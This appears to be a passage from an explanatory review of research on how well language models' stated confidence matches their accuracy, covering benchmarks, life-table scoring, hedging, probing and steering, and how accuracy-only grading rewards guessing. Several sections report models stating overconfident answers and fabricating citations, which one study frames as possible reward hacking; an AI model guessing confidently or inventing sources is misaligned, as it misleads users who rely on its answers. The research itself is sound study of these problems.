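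Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. Weighting the paper's results for each model by the number of questions gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same nine-point gap. The table shows simple averages over the 11 models, with the differences calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Content | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |
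| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Predicted age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. But four models got at least 95% of the puzzles right, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was underconfident by 15 points. The other seven got 29% to 45% right and stated average confidences of 64% to 90%. The researchers kept only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, removing any that at least one model had failed to answer in a usable format.

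HaluEval results need to be interpreted differently because the researchers supplied the answers, and about half were deliberately false. Accuracy is therefore fixed at 52% and doesn't measure how hard the models found the task. Overconfidence here means the models accepted too many false answers. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, while o3's was 54%.

### Checking confidence against life tables

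Question sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical item describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model must predict his age at death and state how likely the prediction is to fall within 5 years of the truth. Other items change the sex, the age already reached and the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

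The researchers calculate the true probability from official American life tables. Let qᵢ be the chance that a person of the given sex who reaches age i dies at that age. The chance that someone now aged a survives to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

and the chance that a prediction k is right to within r years is

p = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ, summed from i = k − r to i = k + r

LifeEval therefore gives a probability to compare with each stated confidence, whereas an ordinary test only marks each answer right or wrong. It also gives an independent measure of difficulty, which is one minus the highest p that any prediction could achieve. This scoring departed from the preregistered plan, which would have marked each prediction right or wrong.

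With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points between the two conditions, while the true probability rose by 82.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models. Their mean ECE was 0.037, against 0.150, and their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't respond at all. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty.

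Some models may have remembered the life tables. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, the researchers found clear use of specific table values in 71% to 72% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But memory can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage, because the two Claude reasoning models almost never showed clear use of the tables, yet had lower ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) than all six chat models. The hard-easy pattern also remained when the researchers kept only answers with no sign of the tables.

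### How noise produces the same pattern

People show a hard-easy pattern too, and Michael and colleagues favour an explanation from research on human judgment. A question's difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through an imperfect impression of that difficulty. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy, even in someone with no general tendency to be overconfident.

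Suppose, for example, that half of a test's questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The model classifies each question as easy or hard, and its classification is correct three times in four. It then answers 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of the questions it classifies as easy correctly, and 60% of those it classifies as hard. If it states 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated.

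If we sort the questions by their real difficulty, the model's average confidence on the easy ones is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, which is 15 points too low. On the hard ones it is 65%, which is 15 points too high. The model looks underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, even though it made the best possible use of a noisy impression.

The pattern alone therefore doesn't prove a bias towards high confidence. An average gap such as Michael and colleagues' nine points also depends partly on the mix of questions, and would have been smaller on a test with more science questions and fewer logic puzzles. The LifeEval results are harder to explain this way. The question states the margin of 1 or 20 years, so a model whose confidence barely changes with the margin is failing to use information it has.

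### Newer models, larger models and reasoning

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Fifty are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Fifty are precise calculations, and fifty require a particular word from a well-known book. The last fifty are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

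Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was among the newest models. Its stated confidence levels clustered either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The paper compares these scores with 0.1875, the expected result of guessing among four options and always stating 25%. Five models did worse than that, but this doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated. A model that gets 70% right and always states 70% has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Flash-Lite's score is stronger evidence of poor calibration because it is above 0.25, the worst score a constant, calibrated confidence can get. The evidence is also weak for the claim that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated,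 because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy and tied for the best Brier score to three decimal places.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that, so they were underconfident. Perhaps some of the answers were easier to guess from the options than the researchers intended. Refusals also affected the scores, because some OpenAI and Google models declined to quote copyrighted books and the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess at 25%.

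Within each family and generation, the larger models had better Brier scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, those with 14 and 32 billion parameters generally gave more reliable confidences than smaller ones, although the gains levelled off. The smallest models' confidences were often close to chance. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, so accuracy wasn't a dependable guide to calibration.

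Reasoning also helped in Tao and colleagues' comparison, where the reasoning models had much lower calibration error than the others and slightly better discrimination. But more reasoning isn't always better. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of effort, its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened to 0.121 at high effort.

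Small reasoning models can still report mostly high confidence, even when they are wrong. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to each question in a mathematics set from three open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high confidence. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution of confidence scores a confidence prior.

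They found that it also gets in the way of training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model actually produces. If a model states confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the push that training gives to that choice is

πᵢ × (expected reward for cᵢ − average reward)

A model that gives 20% as its confidence only once in a thousand answers learns very slowly that 20% is sometimes the right confidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for good Brier scores, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

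### A model's own answer and a user's

Chat software marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this labeling affects the model's confidence. They took questions from MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, placed each of the four answer options either in the model's part of the conversation or in the user's message, and then asked the model to rate that option.

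Six open models from three families rated the same options higher when they were presented as the model's own. The average difference was 18 points for percentages, 27 points for a seven-step word scale, and 16 points for the probability of the token "True". For percentages, the difference was 35 points in the larger Qwen3 model but only 1.5 points in the larger Llama model. In GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points across the three measures. Chatbots' tendency to agree too readily with users would have pushed the ratings in the opposite direction.

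Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias and attribute it to a model's implicit trust in how it produces answers. The effect could have a simpler cause, because in the main test the models hadn't chosen the options placed in their part of the conversation, and the wording of the percentage question changed from "your answer" to "the answer" along with the position. Still, the effect also appeared on three other tests, including GSM8K, where average differences ranged from about 8 to 20 points.

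Their remedy is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for a rating. This improved calibration in nearly every comparison, but the test made improvement easy. When the options appeared as the model's own, average confidence per option ranged from 49% to 79%, depending on the measure, though only one option in four was right. Almost anything that lowered confidence would have brought it closer to 25%. The paper doesn't report AUROC, and its plots show no clear separation between right and wrong options, so the remedy may correct the level of confidence without helping much to tell right answers from wrong ones.

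The result suggests why the two kinds of separate turn had different effects in 2023. A second message in the same conversation, which made GPT-3.5's single guesses worse calibrated, still presents the answer as the model's own, whereas a new chat, which helped GPT-4, does not. Overconfidence on HaluEval may have a similar cause, because Michael and colleagues' prompt told the models that the supplied answers were their own.

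### Hedging words

People usually express how sure they are with phrases like "I think" or "I'm sure" rather than percentages, and models have learned from this kind of writing. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) first studied how such phrases in a prompt affect a model's answers. They added 50 phrases to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and had GPT-3 complete them.

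Across four question sets, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after hedges and other weakening phrases, and 40% after phrases of certainty. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Accuracy was about 63% with no added phrase, so most phrases lowered it. Explicit percentages were no better a guide to accuracy, as GPT-3 was right 57% of the time after "I'm 90% sure it's". GPT-4 showed a smaller effect in the same direction, with 82% accuracy after hedges and 79% after phrases such as "I'm certain".

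Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. In its text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, phrases of certainty were more than twice as common in questions as in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error." Hedges were about twice as common in answers, where people often used them to be polite. Among 100 sampled uses of "100%", three expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". A model trained to continue such text could plausibly learn to associate hedges with helpful answers.

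The researchers then tried to teach GPT-3 to hedge its answers, using about 50 examples in the prompt, as in the arithmetic experiment. One set of examples included a hedge wherever GPT-3 gave the right answer a probability below 0.5, and another included a phrase of certainty wherever the probability was above 0.5. On 100 trivia questions, GPT-3's hedged answers were right 74% of the time and its unhedged answers 83%. With phrases of certainty, accuracy was about 80% whether or not GPT-3 used one. Accuracy was 63% when the phrase came before the answer and 80% when it came after.

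Hedging is a better guide to accuracy in more recent models. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, a judge model scored how much doubt the wording of each response conveyed. These scores had lower calibration error and better discrimination than either stated numbers or token probabilities. Part of this advantage came from detecting failed responses rather than expressed doubt, because small models often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge scored those responses as uncertain when many of them were also wrong.

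### What depends on the prompt

Some findings recur under quite different prompts. Models tend to give high, round numbers, and their confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder. Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same family. Changing the prompt improves calibration more than discrimination. Overconfidence is less consistent, since it disappears on easy questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test.

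The best way to ask is far less settled. Tian and colleagues concluded that numbers work as well as words or better, while Tao and colleagues found words clearly better. But Tian and colleagues used a fixed list of phrases, and Tao and colleagues used a judge that read the whole response. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who also used a fixed list, found that ratings in words changed the most depending on whose answer the model was rating.

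The studies disagree about whether training a model to be a chatbot damages its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it did. In the smaller Qwen3 model, the ECE of the option probabilities rose from 0.04 before this training to 0.24 after it, and the calibration of stated percentages also got worse. Tao and colleagues, also using Qwen3 models, found that such training improved the calibration of token probabilities, stated numbers and hedges. They had their models reason briefly before answering, and averaged their token measure over the whole response. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues allowed no reasoning and measured confidence in all four options, including the three wrong ones. Neither group tested which of these differences explains the disagreement.

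## Whether stated confidence reports an internal signal

A model could state well-calibrated confidence without drawing on anything about its own answer. It might imitate how people in its training text treat some questions as easy and others as hard, stating 90% confidence for capital cities and 30% for minor medieval battles. If its own accuracy followed the same pattern, these numbers would be right on average. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that models may learn such rules, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Comparing stated confidence with the answer key can't rule this out, so researchers also have to compare it with something inside the model.

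### Faithful confidence

Stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) scores each response by the gap between how decisively the model makes a claim and its intrinsic confidence in that claim. Yona and colleagues hold that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

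Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it gives the same answer every time, and 40 of those answers are right. On the other 50 it repeats its answer 40% of the time, and 20 are right. If it states 60% confidence for every question, it is perfectly calibrated but unfaithful, because its stated confidence is the same for both groups even though its consistency differs. If it states 100% for the first group and 40% for the second, it is faithful but overconfident on the first group, where 80% of the answers are right.

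Like sampling agreement, faithful confidence therefore misses mistakes that the model makes every time. Yona and colleagues accept this because they doubt that models can separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to do better. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with 25% errors and an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the errors to 5% also meant losing 52% of the right answers. A faithful model could give those answers with a hedge. The 2024 paper found that nearly all models answered decisively even when they were quite uncertain, and that when prompts did produce hedges, the hedges matched the uncertainty poorly. Eikema and colleagues later trained models to hedge more faithfully.

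### Early tests of self-knowledge

Anthropic's July 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested models with up to 52 billion parameters in two ways. The first measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when judging its own answer. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Adding examples improved calibration, and showing the model five of its own answers for comparison made its judgments more accurate, especially on questions with short answers.

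The second method measured P(IK), the probability that "I know", before the model had proposed any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, using an extra output, how many would be right. They had also tried having the model write a percentage, but dropped this after seeing no major gain on new subjects. P(IK) is therefore evidence about what a model can learn to predict, not about what it says. The table gives the AUROC of P(IK) for the largest model.

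| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone helped with every other subject, though only slightly with some. Calibration carried over less well, and the model was mostly underconfident on new subjects. P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article.

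P(IK) could still have measured how hard a question is in general. To check, the researchers took two models, A and B, with the same design but different training text, and compared their P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only A got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 40.9% and 47.7%. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, which general difficulty can't explain because it would be the same for both models.

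But each model had trained on a record of its own successes, and could have learned from that record which topics it tends to get wrong. The researchers therefore also trained each model on the other's record. If a model has some access to its own knowledge, it should learn to predict its own successes better than another model can. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's successes equally well (0.863). This is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

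### Reading and changing activations

At each token and layer, a model computes activations, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Researchers can train a linear probe on these numbers, as Lin and colleagues did on GPT-3 embeddings, and the probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. To compare two directions u and v, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

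These methods support different conclusions. Two measures of confidence could correlate because both follow the difficulty of the question. A successful probe, as with GPT-3, shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. If steering changes the stated confidence, the activations affect the output, but steering may simply favour high or low numbers without making them match accuracy any better.

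Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied probes and steering to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its chance of solving the problem. The researchers trained one probe to predict how often the model was right over 50 attempts, and a second to predict its stated confidence. In a Qwen model, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions and the second up to 85%, but the cosine between their directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

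A cosine near zero is only weak evidence that confidence and accuracy information are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, and different sets of weights can predict the same thing about equally well. Miao and Ungar therefore removed from the activations ten directions that predicted accuracy, and found that a confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. In the reverse test, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. These results suggest that the two kinds of information are largely but not entirely separate.

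The relationship also depended on the prompt. With directions defined by subtracting average activations, Miao and Ungar found a cosine as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the shift, though the request for a solution may have.

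Adding a steering vector three quarters as long as a typical activation raised a Mistral model's mean stated confidence on mathematics problems from 64.7% to 99.0%, and subtracting it lowered the mean to 23.1%. Miao and Ungar then adjusted the steering for each question so that stated confidence would match the accuracy predicted by the first probe. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

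The experiment doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that models have the information they need but fail to read it out. The accuracy estimates came from a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong, and steering made the model state the probe's estimate. The probe also used activations from before the model answered, so it could predict how likely the model was to solve a problem but not whether a particular solution was right. It may largely have measured the difficulty of the problem.

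In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters, replaced each with the right answer, and kept the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components accounted for most of the effect. Overwriting the output of ten components with fixed averages reduced the Llama model's ECE on a trivia set from 0.570 to 0.018. But its Brier score was then 0.161, and a model that is right 20% of the time can score 0.16 by always stating 20%. The change may have lowered the model's confidence without making it more informative.

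### When a model forms its confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it could form an estimate as it answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The model processes each position using only the text up to that point, so its activations at the line break can't reflect the request. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, shifting those activations towards high or low confidence should have had no effect on the rating.

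The push at the line break changed the rating, but the same push one token later had no effect. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the rating. This order suggests that the model stores an estimate just after the answer and reads it out later.

The researchers then copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying between two questions with high ratings had much less effect. They also blocked the last token from drawing on selected parts of the prompt. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an unrelated token did.

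The evidence for storage is strong, but the line break isn't the only route. Blocking it left most ratings unchanged, and with a longer prompt the block had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the tokens in between. The main results held in a smaller Qwen model and, with one exception, in a reasoning model. Kumaran and colleagues also found that probes could predict correctness and confidence at positions where steering had no effect, so information that a probe finds at a position may not affect the rating from there.

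The stored estimate was more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe the estimate as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the ratings separated correct from incorrect answers slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75, so much of what the ratings added must have been unrelated to correctness.

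### Correctness or commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that the ratings also reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In the first stage of the experiment, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to an imaginary user or abstained with "I don't know". The first stage never mentioned this choice. Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted the two outcomes:

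gap = AUROC for commitment − AUROC for correctness

Across eight models and several question sets, prompts and rating formats, the average gap was +0.16. The gap was close to zero for token probabilities. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but they were better at separating answers a model would later keep from those it would withdraw.

This gap alone doesn't show that the ratings measure anything besides correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is a perfectly calibrated estimate of the chance that its answer is correct, and it commits to an answer whenever that estimate is above 70%. Its confidence then predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness less well, because some of the answers it rates at 80% are wrong.

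Kumaran therefore used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence about correctness, and removed the part of the verbal confidence ratings that this probability could predict. In the four models that didn't write out reasoning, the rest of the ratings still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probability that the ratings could predict, the rest of token probability still predicted correctness (0.69).

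Kumaran argues that if a rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither outcome. That holds only if the noise doesn't also affect the later decision. Suppose a familiar-sounding answer has a 60% chance of being right, but the model's internal estimate is 90%. If the model states 90% and later commits to the answer, the extra 30 points predict commitment but not correctness, even though the model was estimating correctness throughout. The results show that the ratings and the later decisions share something unrelated to accuracy, which could be a separate readiness to commit or an error in estimating correctness that affects both.

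Kumaran found the same pattern inside Gemma 4 31B. Right after the answer and before any mention of abstaining, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Kumaran also took the direction associated with high ratings, removed the part it shared with token probability, and steered the model along what remained. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, so the signal behind the ratings can also influence what the model does, though this was tested in only one model.

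### Thirty models compared

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered eight sets of classification questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen option was 0.135. A correlation of that size means that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other (0.135² ≈ 0.018). When the ratings and probabilities were averaged for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48, but a user deciding about one answer needs the two to agree on individual questions.

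Stated confidence didn't follow token probability closely, partly because many models hardly varied their ratings, giving nearly every answer an 8 or a 10. Token probabilities also bunched near 100% in models trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many different internal states produce the same number. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks to the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link to token probability. Telling the models to reflect their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

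The form of the answer can matter as much. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model expressed certainty in 14% of situations where it should have been uncertain when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to give a number. An overconfident number therefore doesn't prove that the model has no internal signal of uncertainty.

The study of 30 models is correlational, and token probability is an imperfect measure of confidence. A weak correlation would also be expected if the models were imitating confidence ratings in their training data. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for such imitation. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence rating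 and the reply. They estimated which documents had more influence on the stated number. The documents about the subject had more influence in about 44% of comparisons for the OLMo2 model with 13 billion parameters, and in about 59% for the version with 7 billion.

Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. But their results hardly changed when they left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this to mean that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the method reveals little about where the number comes from.

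### Where the findings conflict

The weak correlation in 30 models is compatible with the stored estimate in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues found that the stored estimate contains much information that token probability doesn't, so a rating based on it could differ widely from token probability. An internal signal can also affect the rating without predicting accuracy well.

The studies disagree about how much information a model has about its own mistakes. Miao and Ungar believe that the model has this information but fails to express it. In Gemma 4, however, the probe for correctness did no better than the ratings and the token probability combined, which leaves little hidden information to recover. The results may differ because Miao and Ungar's main examples were mathematics problems, whose difficulty may be apparent before the model starts, while Kumaran used multiple-choice questions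 about facts and probed the model after it had answered.

The experiments on Gemma are evidence against the simplest kind of imitation, in which the rating depends only on how hard the question sounds. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's activations with averages, high ratings fell to the lowest level, so the rating also depends on the answer. It is less clear whether the rating depends on anything specific to the model that gave the answer. Another model reading the same question and answer might form the same estimate. The 2022 comparison of models A and B on a similar question, for P(IK), gave a mixed result.

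## Why models are rewarded for guessing, and training that rewards admitting doubt

The way companies train and test models may explain much of the models' overconfidence. In a *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop an argument from a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI. The researchers argue that next-word training produces hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently, even when the training text contains no errors. They also argue that most tests then reward a model for guessing when it could abstain, for example by answering "I don't know".

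### Why true text still leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues link writing true statements to recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier that labels a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Suppose that half the texts to classify come from error-free training text and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

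error rate of the model's own text ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, compares the share of training text above the threshold with the share of the model's own text above it. If |V|/|E| and δ are both negligible, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must produce false birthdays.

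For facts that follow no pattern, a model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because every capital appears many times.

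The result depends on δ being small, which Kalai and colleagues call a weak form of calibration. They argue that next-word training keeps δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would make them fit the training text better. This kind of calibration concerns the probability a model assigns to a text, not the confidence it states. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ because its output looks nothing like the training text. The theorem therefore applies to models that have had only next-word training, and later training can reduce the errors.

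The assumption of error-free text is unrealistic, but the errors in real text should make matters worse. The birthday result also assumes that the facts are random and that each has only one wording. It doesn't explain why models often invent references to books and articles, even though most published works are mentioned several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store titles less reliably than a database would.

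### How grading rewards a guess

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

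Such grading can favour a much less reliable model. The researchers gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The last column subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

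On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of L points for each wrong answer changes the expected score of a guess to

p − (1 − p)L

The expected score from answering is positive only if p, the probability of being correct, exceeds L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the penalty must be t/(1 − t). With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

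No single confidence threshold for answering suits every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about a lift's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. They tested this with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent.

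| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, with check | Score with stated penalty of 1, one answer | Score with stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it. When the researchers penalized errors, the check raised every score, even when they didn't mention the penalty in the question. This suggests that the penalty matters more here than announcing it. The check also helped when the researchers stated in the question that errors carried no penalty, but there they used a different version, which chose the better of the two answers and never abstained.

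Without the check, the models used the stated penalties poorly. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment doesn't test whether optimising models for such scores would make them guess less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions leaves out hedges such as "I would guess".

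### Disputes about the cause

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) disputes the 2025 version of Kalai and colleagues' argument. It contends that the transformer, the network design behind these language models, inevitably produces hallucinations, so better benchmarks and rewards can't cure them. Kalai and colleagues partly agree, since the first half of their argument predicts that next-word training causes errors whatever the rewards. But a model that doesn't know an answer can abstain instead of stating a falsehood. GPT-5-mini got fewer questions right than o4-mini but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it abstained more often.

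Showing that rewards cause the guessing is harder. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally. In a preregistered study, Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models at different stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in models with only next-word training to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations also raised it sharply in the further-trained models, but not in those with only next-word training.

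Those results fit the incentive account, but one planned test did not. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions that most invited it, but found no such pattern. The later models may simply have been following the instruction to supply citations. As Naboulsi notes, showing that a reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training. Researchers have run such experiments on stated confidence.

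### A reward for stating the true probability

A penalty for wrong answers builds in one level of acceptable risk, whereas a model that states an accurate probability lets each user choose a threshold. Training can encourage this with a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one example. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected squared error is

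p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different confidence, so the error is lowest at q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected error of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33.

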